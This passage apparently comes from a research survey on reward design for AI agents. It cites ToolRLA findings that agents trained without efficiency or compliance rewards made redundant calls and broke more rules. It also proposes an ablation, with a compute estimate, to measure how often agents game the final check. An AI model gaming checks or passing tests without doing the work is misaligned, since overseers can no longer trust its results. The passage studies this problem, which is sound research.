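*ToolRLA* (2026) reports a smaller effect in the same direction. The agent made redundant calls and completed 3 percentage points fewer tasks without the efficiency reward, and it broke more rules without the compliance reward.

None of these experiments removes the outcome, process and effort rewards in turn and also measures how often the agent games the final check. A full comparison would cover all eight combinations of the three rewards, counting the untrained model as the one with none. Each of the small mathematics runs by Lee and colleagues took about 48 hours on one graphics processor, so training the other seven versions at that scale would take about 336 hours. Agents that run software take more compute to train, and somebody would also have to inspect the passing attempts for work the tests missed.
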